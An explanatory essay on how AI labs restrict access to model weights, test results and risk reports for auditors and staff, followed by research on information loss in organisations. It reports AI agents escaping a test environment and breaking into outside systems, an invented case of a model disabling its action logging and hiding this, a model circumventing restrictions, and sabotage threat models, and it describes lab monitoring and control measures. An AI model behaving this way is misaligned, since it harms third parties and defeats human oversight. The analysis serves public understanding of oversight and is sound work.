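# Who gets to see inside AI models: access for outside auditors and restricted reporting within AI labs

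## What does an AI lab know that others do not?

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The leading American labs mostly sell access to their models and keep the models on computers they control. A customer sends in text and gets text back. The lab can also look at the numbers inside the model, run unreleased versions and read unpublished test results. It decides who else may do these things, within the limits of its contracts and a few recent laws. It restricts access for outsiders, including the organisations that audit models for safety, and for its own staff, some of whom learn only what their task requires.

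Does restricting information inside a lab only stop leaks, or does it also lead people to hoard what they know and soften what they pass on? And how much can outsiders find out about a model from the part that a lab lets them see?

### What a lab holds

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula for predicting what comes next in a text. Its weights are the numbers in that formula, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The research institute RAND defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

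A network processes text through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. They differ with every input, and researchers study them for traces of information that the model uses but doesn't write out. A gradient measures how much some result, such as the size of the model's error, would change if one of the numbers in the network changed slightly. Training depends on gradients. Casper, Kolt and colleagues explained in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors can also use them to search efficiently for inputs that make a model misbehave.

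The network's last step is to compute a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*, where z is the score. Suppose only three tokens could start the reply to a dangerous request, and "Sorry" scores 2, "Sure" scores 1 and the third scores 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A customer who asks once will probably see a refusal, but someone who can read the probabilities can see that roughly one reply in four would start with "Sure".

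Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Labs usually hide the unedited text, called the raw chain of thought, from customers. It can reveal abilities and risks that the final answer does not, but it is an imperfect record. Anthropic (2025) found that Claude Opus 4's written reasoning did not consistently reflect what had driven its answers.

A lab has many versions of a model, of which the public sees only one. Some are checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Researchers can use them to look for when a behaviour appeared. Another is a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers want this version because if a model refuses a harmful task, they can't tell whether it could have done it.

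Internal-only models are ones a lab runs or tests but has not released. Anthropic disclosed two of these in August 2026, calling them Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time, and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

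Labs may withhold more models from the public. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. Released models can also matter inside a lab, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that does privileged work there, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it.

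The lab also knows what text and code its models were trained on, the settings of the training run and the computing power used, which can help an auditor trace a fault to its origin. It has internal test scores, along with the prompts, marking rules and logs needed to judge whether those scores mean anything. Its incident logs record when a model or a safeguard failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds ordinary paperwork, such as board minutes and approval emails, to the list of things an auditor might want.

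A lab can hold records without anyone there knowing what they contain. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of model activity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, too many for people to review, so the company used Claude. Records can also be missing. On the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate model answers, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters against biological-weapons requests and the logging, so reviewers never saw the traffic. This went on for eleven months, according to The Next Web.

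### Who may learn of it

The people who train or test a particular model are the smallest group with inside knowledge of it. They can usually open the transcripts, rerun a test and look up which checkpoint it used. How much other staff see varies by lab and by project. Anthropic blacked out some passages in the public version of its 2025 report on Opus 4 but let its technical employees in general read them, along with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

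Safety committees and boards have the authority to stop a release, but they depend largely on summaries that staff write for them. Some labs have another body of this kind, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which since April 2026 has been entitled to regular briefings and can request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

Outside auditors are hard to rank by how much they see, because a contract may let them see more than most employees do on one subject and nothing on another. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sixteen days apart, and they were based on quite different material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*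 (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version and extensive other non-public data.

AI labs give governments some information because the law requires it and some voluntarily. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters to attack. The public gets the released product and whatever the lab publishes about it, mainly system cards, which describe a model's properties and risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can read monitoring data in real time.

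Outsiders may learn only part of what a lab finds. In an invented example, a lab tests an unreleased model as a programming agent. In 4 of 2,000 runs, the model turns off the software that records its actions, finishes the task and leaves this out of its final summary.

| Circle | What it might see |
|---|---|
| Project team | The four transcripts, the raw chain of thought in each, and the checkpoint, which the team can run again |
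| Other staff | A post in an internal channel, or nothing if the project is restricted |
| Safety committee and board | A paragraph with the rate (0.2%), the team's explanation and a planned fix |
| Outside auditor | The same paragraph, plus the transcripts if the contract covers them and the auditor knows to ask |
| Government | A line in a periodic summary, or a separate report if the law counts the event as an incident |
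| Public | A sentence some weeks later about rare attempts to avoid monitoring, or a redacted passage |

Details can be lost along this chain without anyone lying. A board has no time to read 2,000 transcripts, and the public sentence may omit the method because somebody could copy it. But the main question is whether the model was confused or concealing something, and the best evidence on that is in the transcripts and the chain of thought, which most of the circles never see.

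Before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's review, which The Next Web described, called the section it covered candid and largely faithful. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about model alignment, when the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The review acknowledged in its opening lines that a company's own model is hardly an independent judge. Still, without the review, an ordinary reader would not have known whether the redaction mattered.

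### Reasons for secrecy

Labs have three main reasons for keeping all this close, and they cover different things.

One reason for secrecy is that the weights could be stolen. RAND describes them as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, and a thief could use them directly. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study by the security company Irregular, lists 38 distinct ways to attack them, with attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study. A stolen copy would run without the lab's filters, and the lab could not recall it. The risk of theft is a very good reason to let almost nobody copy the weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold a test result, since knowing that a model failed a test does not let anyone run the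 model.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from what an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) states as a general rule that, leaving resources aside, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Even summary figures can reveal sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues point out that how a lab divides its computing power between internal and public models would reveal its research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research. They therefore suggest that labs publish only rounded or normalised figures and give regulators or auditors the rest in confidence.

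Some findings are also dangerous to disclose. A detailed account of how a model helped with a step in making a pathogen would help the next person who tried it. Brundage and colleagues note that labs already withhold details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models for this reason. Descriptions of safeguards carry a similar risk, because they could show an attacker, or a misaligned model, how to get around them. In 2025, Anthropic cited both misuse and commercial sensitivity as grounds for its redactions. It redacted commercially sensitive passages only where it judged that the public benefit of revealing them was too small to justify doing so.

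Labs also have a motive to withhold information that would embarrass them, though they tend not to cite it. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to reveal evidence of weak safeguards or poor internal processes. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab removed a passage because it would help a poisoner or because it would make the lab look bad. Compulsory publication might not solve this. Charnock and colleagues report METR's concern that pressure to publish could discourage labs from examining their own practices closely, since they would then have to report what they found.

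### Reasons for disclosure

One reason for a lab to share its records with outsiders is that preparing them can reveal mistakes the lab had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them. In August, before any auditor had found anything, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident.

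Outsiders also find problems directly. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite this exercise in favour of openness. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might also have caught the excessive flattery that OpenAI's own tests missed in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, though there is no way to check this.

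Disclosure also lets outsiders check a lab's claims. A company that profits from releasing a model has an interest in finding it safe, even when everyone involved is honest. Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low in February 2026, then raised that rating to low in August. The February report had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and the filters on them had been off the whole time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but because of that omission, no outside reader of the February report could have spotted the error.

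Charnock and colleagues admit that a written report is hard to verify without access to the systems it describes, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published statements leave a record that regulators can later use against them. That record deters misleading statements only if the truth eventually comes out, which is more likely when outsiders have access. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to read the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do. They prefer this to publishing everything because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

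Finally, early warning gives other people time to prepare. Transformer argues that if a lab learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. Early warning has already been tried in computer security. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it gave a limited set of partners access so that they could work on defence. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in a reply that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that many companies secured their systems in those months. This is his own account of a decision he made, and he concedes that it could have gone better. Other firms had only what Anthropic published before the release, including benchmark results and news of a leap in the model's hacking ability,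 and could not test their own systems against the model.

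## Who inside a lab is told what?

While research is under way, AI labs restrict which of their staff may know about a project or use an unreleased model. When staff write up the risks, the labs also decide which colleagues may read the full text. Anthropic has published detailed rules on who reads its risk reports. The main account of secrecy around OpenAI's research projects comes from anonymous sources.

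### Secrecy around research projects

OpenAI calls its need-to-know system "tenting". The Financial Times described it in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarised the story. Only staff who have been "read in", or formally admitted, to a project may have information about it, whether through code, data or conversation. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, researchers on the project were not supposed to discuss it with colleagues who hadn't been read in.

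The early version of tenting seems to have been crude. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". Under a rule like that, a safety researcher would have needed access to the whole project to learn a single fact about a model. The same person said OpenAI gradually began telling more people about the parts they needed to know, while keeping the rest from them. Tenting also reportedly slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together.

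This is one newspaper's reporting about 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the practice since. It is also unclear from the reporting whether safety staff have access to every tented project. Their access matters more for catching dangerous behaviour than the fingerprint scanners OpenAI reportedly installed around the same time.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, another summary of the story, says OpenAI had been tightening its security since 2024 but sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. DeepSeek was accused of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Tenting does little to prevent distillation, since any customer can collect outputs. It is more useful against an employee who takes a training method to a competitor, or a spy who hopes to learn everything from one recruit.

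Anthropic has put more of its approach in writing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken publicly about compartmentalising the company's key technical secrets. The security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 describe how this might work, with several clearance levels, a classification scheme for data, and separate permissions for each role. These would govern access to training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run), among other things. One aim is to limit the "blast radius" of an attack, or how much an intruder gains from a single break-in.

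The plans are stricter about weights, to which nobody would have standing access. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. The employee would then get temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Researchers would otherwise work through tools that never expose the weights directly. Anthropic would also plant fake weights to detect anyone looking for the real ones. The company called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

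In May 2025 Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of the security standard those plans were meant to meet. Its policy defined them as insiders who have access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A lab that can't promise to stop such people from stealing the weights has a good reason to keep their number small.

Besides theft, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, considers insiders who might misuse a model. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, labs should ensure that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not get significant help from a model in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require compartmentalisation, monitoring or other controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. A lab could limit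 what people do with a model in these ways and still tell them everything about its risks.

Secrecy about training is harder to separate from safety. Anthropic also keeps training details from outsiders, declining on competitive grounds to disclose the size of its training data or the main public datasets it uses, according to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers for openness. Staff can often discuss a safety finding without such details. They don't need to know a model's hyperparameters, for example, to learn that it tried to avoid monitoring. But some findings concern the training itself. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, as thezvi noted. A colleague would need to know a good deal about that run to judge how much the training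 on misaligned behaviour mattered.

Press reports have also described limits on publication or internal access at Google DeepMind, Meta and Safe Superintelligence, the startup Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Limits on publication show little about what staff know, because a lab can refuse to publish a paper that every employee has read.

### Models that only some staff may use

Some internal-only models are used across a company, while others are open to only a few people. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. Anthropic doesn't expect Model 1, the other unreleased model in its August report, to be widely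 used even inside the company.

OpenAI limited one of its research models to a much smaller group of staff. The company's technical report on its July 2026 security incident describes the model as about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, and trained to be persistent and to work with other AI agents. During a test of hacking skills, agents running mainly on this model escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then closed the model to its own researchers.

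By 23 July OpenAI had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day it shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family, which it had identified only after the first shutdowns. Staff also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI now decides case by case whether a job may use such models again, with limits on network access and extra monitoring.

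OpenAI published this account under its own name and included dates, so it is firmer evidence than the tenting story, but outsiders still can't easily check who has access.

Restricting access to a model also makes it harder to study. Researchers can still read records of what it did, and OpenAI reviewed millions of recorded runs for its investigation. But answering a new question about the model's behaviour may require a new run, which fewer people can now start.

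OpenAI also halted a limited internal rollout of a model after it kept looking for ways around its restrictions, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The company turned the incidents into new tests, did more alignment work, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored restricted access. In one test, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only in Slack, the workplace chat service. After finding a better way to train a small language model, the model followed the public instructions of the benchmark it was working on instead of OpenAI's. A lab that shares information on a need-to-know basis therefore has to ensure that both its employees and its models keep that information confidential.

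Keeping a model for internal use prevents customers from misusing it but does much less to prevent sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic's policy treats sabotage as most relevant in the near term to models that AI companies use extensively in their own work, because such a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Fewer outsiders would also have a chance to notice sabotage by a model that is only used internally.

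If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly, the policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so the rule depends on the company's own judgement.

### How a risk report moves through Anthropic

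Anthropic's policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 specifies who handles the report at each stage.

| Who | What they receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | The underlying evidence | Assess the risks and write the draft |
| Internal reviewers | The draft | Look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence |
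| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report, internal feedback and any outside feedback | Approve the report and decide on development and release |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The approved report, the decision and the internal feedback | Oversee, and in one case must also approve |
| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions | May object to the redactions |
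| All regular-clearance staff | A minimally redacted report | May report breaches of the policy |
| Public | A redacted report | – |

Anthropic tried out the drafting and review stages in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against it or others in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Two members of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for holes in its safety claims, wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an independent one. Both groups of reviewers had evidence that was not in the report. They agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The drafters did not accept every criticism, and they published the report before settling the disagreements.

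As a result, readers could see where Anthropic's experts disagreed. The 2026 policy requires the company to send internal feedback to the board and the Trust, but does not require it to publish that feedback.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision promptly afterwards. They must approve the report only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. A company could easily abuse this argument, so the extra check makes sense.

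The Trust is a group of trustees who can choose some of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 it has also had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for risk reports. thezvi noted that, by the time of the August report, the Trust had not used its separate power to request an outside review, and he urged it to do so next time.

Anthropic has at times made the full text available to more people than the policy's minimum of 200. With its April 2026 risk update, it made the redacted passages available to technical employees in general and said that some outside reviewers would see them too. It planned to ask all the reviewers, internal and external, whether the redactions were appropriate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had received a version for an earlier review that included five passages withheld from the public,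 along with a draft of the internal review. Ordinary readers see much less. In the public version of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic redacted one appendix entirely, including its title.

Employees who read the full report also help decide whether outsiders should read it. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and is "significantly redacted", meaning that the cuts would keep a reader from meaningfully judging its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted. The policy relies on employees who have seen the full version to speak up if they think it is. That could work well, since it is hard to mislead 200 people about a document they have all read. But they have to compare the two versions and be willing to challenge their employer.

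Anthropic has made it easier for staff to report possible breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version let them notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. The current version also lets them go to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels are for breaches of the policy, though, and an employee may be worried about a risk that doesn't involve one.

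Even people with the full text may learn of a problem late. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the August 2026 report covered events only until 15 July. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it must review in the next report whether that decision still seems reasonable, but by then staff may have been using the model for months.

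The policy is a set of promises, and Anthropic can change it with the board's approval after consulting the Trust. About once a year, the company is supposed to commission an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't cover whether the risk assessments were right.

### Who hears about risks at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what the most advanced models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. It also oversees the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It sits above management and is responsible for independent oversight of safety and security.

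After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI regularly briefed the committee on its new security controls and how much they were slowing research. The committee also oversaw the company's review of the incident. It could therefore weigh the controls' benefits against the slowdown in research, but much of its information came from the management it was overseeing. OpenAI's description of the two bodies does not include how many other employees may read the advisory group's assessments, so there is no figure to compare with Anthropic's 200.

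It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the staff who assess catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which did this work, and divided the risks among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), published by The Next Web, cites a spokesperson as saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement. If so, it matters a lot how well those leaders share their findings with one another, because a model's hacking ability may matter more if the model can also improve itself.

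OpenAI has begun to specify who must be told about urgent problems and how quickly. It is expanding its use of automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. At any hour, the most serious alerts page someone who can stop the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also drawing up rules on who may shut down or restart a system and who should notify outside organisations affected by a model.

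Such alerts can reach people who would otherwise have no reason to know about a project. Anthropic plans to go further by keeping central logs of all critical AI development and having its models search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It calls the goal "eyes on everything". For this to work, a person or model would need access across the compartments that separate other staff, and the lab would have to trust that person or model with many of its secrets.

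## Why might need-to-know rules make people hoard or distort information?

A manager applying a need-to-know rule has to predict who will need a fact before anyone has tried to use it. This is often easy. A recruiter, for example, doesn't need the settings of a training run. It is harder with a warning sign, because its importance may depend on something only another team knows. Psychologists, economists and sociologists were studying how groups and organisations lose information long before AI labs existed. Most of them weren't studying secrecy rules, so their work is better evidence of how such rules could do harm than of how often they do.

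### Clues that nobody puts together

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students at Miami University to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight in his favour and four against, B and C each had four in favour and four against, and the rest were neutral. In 18 of the groups, every member read all the facts, and 83% of those groups chose A.

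In 38 other groups, every member read A's four bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and no two members read the same pair. Each group still had every fact between them, and the researchers had warned members that their information might differ. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, and all seven happened to start with at least two members who already liked him. Discussion did not correct the error. In the groups where the researchers had arranged the facts to favour B, 61% of members preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards.

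Stasser and Titus thought that people mostly argue for the option they already prefer, and that a fact everyone has read has more chances to come up. If each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

Later experiments found much the same. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 of them by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose information was split among members were about eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. *Quality of group decisions by board members* raises this concern about company boards, which gain little from varied expertise if the directors discuss only what they all know.

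A need-to-know rule splits information on purpose. The students were free to talk and still failed, so a lab that only lets its teams talk to one another might not do much better. The groups that did well were the ones whose members had all read the full file. Some tasks are also easier than choosing a candidate. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* used a murder mystery to test whether groups overlook less when they believe the evidence is sufficient to identify the culprit. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) notes that incomplete sharing doesn't always lead to worse decisions. It tends to do so when the combined facts point to a different answer from the one each person starts with.

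Suppose that 1% of models have a certain hidden fault, and that three teams studying one model each notice a different sign of it. Each sign is four times as common in faulty models as in sound ones. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99. One sign multiplies them by 4, which gives 4 to 99, or about 4%. All three signs together multiply them by 64, which gives 64 to 99, or about 39%. If the lab investigates anything above 10%, a team that has seen only one sign has no reason to raise the alarm, even though the combined evidence is well above the threshold.

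The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that in a sound model one false sign doesn't make another more likely. If all three came from the same broken logging tool, they would count as one sign, and the probability of a fault would go back to about 4%. Even at 39%, the model is more likely to be sound than faulty, so the combined signs justify a closer look but don't establish that the model is faulty.

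### What disappears on the way up

The people who did the work also have to pass information to the people who decide. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that losses along the way limit how large a firm can usefully grow. In his model, each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the superior intended, so α^k is left after *k* steps down the hierarchy. He expected information to degrade on the way up too. His evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and conclusions were sometimes reversed.

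If 90% of a message survives each of four levels, about 66% of it arrives (0.9^4). This assumes that every level loses the same share, that nobody restores what someone below left out, and that every part of the message is equally likely to be lost. The last assumption is the least realistic, because someone shortening a risk assessment will probably keep the conclusion and cut the reservations. The chief executive could therefore receive two-thirds of the message with almost all of the reservations missing.

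To remove levels, a firm has to give each manager more people to supervise. A firm with a hundred workers at the bottom needs four levels if each manager supervises five people, but only three if each supervises ten. With fewer levels, information is retold fewer times, but managers have less time to listen to each person.

Hierarchies also transmit some things better than others. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways managers control work. Control through measured results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control through supervising behavior showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The study looked at control, not warnings, but if warnings follow the same pattern, a failure rate of 0.2% would reach the board intact and the account of what the model was doing in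 those runs would not.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a severe case of this shrinkage at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber O-ring seals. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F. The seals had been damaged on earlier flights. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how NASA reviewed such problems. Engineers at the lowest tier argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top review, they had cut this to two pages and ten minutes, which left out the ambiguity and contradictory data.

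Vaughan called the cause "structural secrecy", which she defined in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) as the way an organisation's structure, and its relations with regulators, hinder people from understanding what goes on in it. People in one department mostly can't see the work of another, specialists use language that outsiders misread, and summaries leave things out. All of this can happen without anyone hiding anything. Vaughan concluded from NASA's archives that middle managers had followed the agency's rules, whereas the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster had indicated that they suppressed information.

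Vaughan's account suggests that circulating information widely is not enough. According to her, everyone knew about the O-ring damage. Engineers and managers had come to regard it as an acceptable risk, one flight at a time, and each safe return seemed to confirm this. NASA also distributed its risk assessments in advance and had people outside the project challenge them. But there was so much paper that these reviewers relied on briefings from the same engineers whose work they were checking. Outside safety regulators were more independent, but they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious. Vaughan observed that a rule guaranteeing wide distribution can leave people knowing less, because they stop reading.

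Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, read her draft and complained, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because although structural secrecy helps explain why the warnings looked weak to people higher up, some of those people heard his objection directly the night before the launch and still chose to go ahead.

### Why people keep things to themselves

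People sometimes withhold information because they don't want to deliver bad news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the "mum effect" in 1970. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes Rosen and Tesser's experiment. While a student worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant should phone home, for either good news or bad. The other participant, who was really an actor, then arrived. Of the 36 students, 35 mentioned the call. Of those who had heard that the news was good, 82% also passed that on, compared with only 26% of those who had heard that it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else.

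In a 1972 follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and a colleague, what students disclosed depended on who asked. All the students told the person concerned about good news, but only half told that person about bad news. When a bystander asked instead, 85% explained what the call was about. This is mildly encouraging for independent safety teams and auditors, because an auditor is closer to a bystander than a project leader whose release date is at stake.

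A later experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, attributed this reluctance mainly to private discomfort about distressing the other person. But messengers also have reason to worry about how they will be judged. In 11 experiments covered by The Psychologist, Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard found that people think less of those who bring bad news, even when the messengers clearly had no control over it.

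Formal duties seem to help people pass on bad news. In an experiment by Head and colleagues, 35 students played middle managers with explicit instructions to pass on budget decisions. They chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Both this setting and Rosen and Tesser's were artificial, but an AI lab is more like the office than the waiting room because its staff have reporting duties.

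Need-to-know rules can encourage people to keep quiet about a problem by making it easier to hide, since fewer people are in a position to discover it independently. Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Reporting bad news about software projects*, ran matching experiments in the United States and Singapore on whether people would report that a project was in trouble. They examined the effects of whether the organisation rewarded or punished bad news and whether the problem could stay hidden. The Americans appeared to respond more to reward and punishment, and the Singaporeans more to whether they could hide the problem. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, suggest that managers can partly counter this silence by stressing how little time is left to fix defects before delivery.

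People also withhold information when a colleague asks for it. Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) called this "knowledge hiding" and described three forms: playing dumb, giving an evasive answer, and openly refusing with a reason ("rationalised hiding"). Smith School of Business' *Research Brief* summarises their studies. In one, 36 employees of a Canadian financial firm filled in daily surveys about requests for knowledge, and just over 10% of the exchanges involved hiding. Surveys of another 194 employees and 105 business students helped to show that distrust of colleagues predicted all three forms.

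A need-to-know rule gives people both an honest reason to refuse and an excuse, and the person asking can't tell which one they are getting. Wiggins and Wang (2025), in *Secrets in the shadows*, describe evasion and playing dumb as particularly damaging to trust at work, and since distrust predicts hiding, these habits could lead to more hiding. People may also enjoy having secrets. In studies with 12,211 participants, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) found that keeping an employer's secrets affects both how stressful and how meaningful work is, with opposite effects on job satisfaction. Staff who enjoy being insiders might be slow to share what they know, though the studies did not set out to test that.

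The 10% figure is low, which is a reason not to assume that people in every compartment are scheming. But it would miss much of what could go wrong in a secretive lab. Connelly and colleagues distinguish hiding from hoarding, and they count withholding as hiding only when someone has requested the information, which an employee can't do for a project they have never heard of.

### What happened in secret programmes

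In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman told a story from his time on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution with no special care. The plant's staff knew how much uranium they had and where they kept it, but nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, so that a much smaller amount of uranium can sustain a chain reaction in solution. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this but had not known how the plant stored the material.

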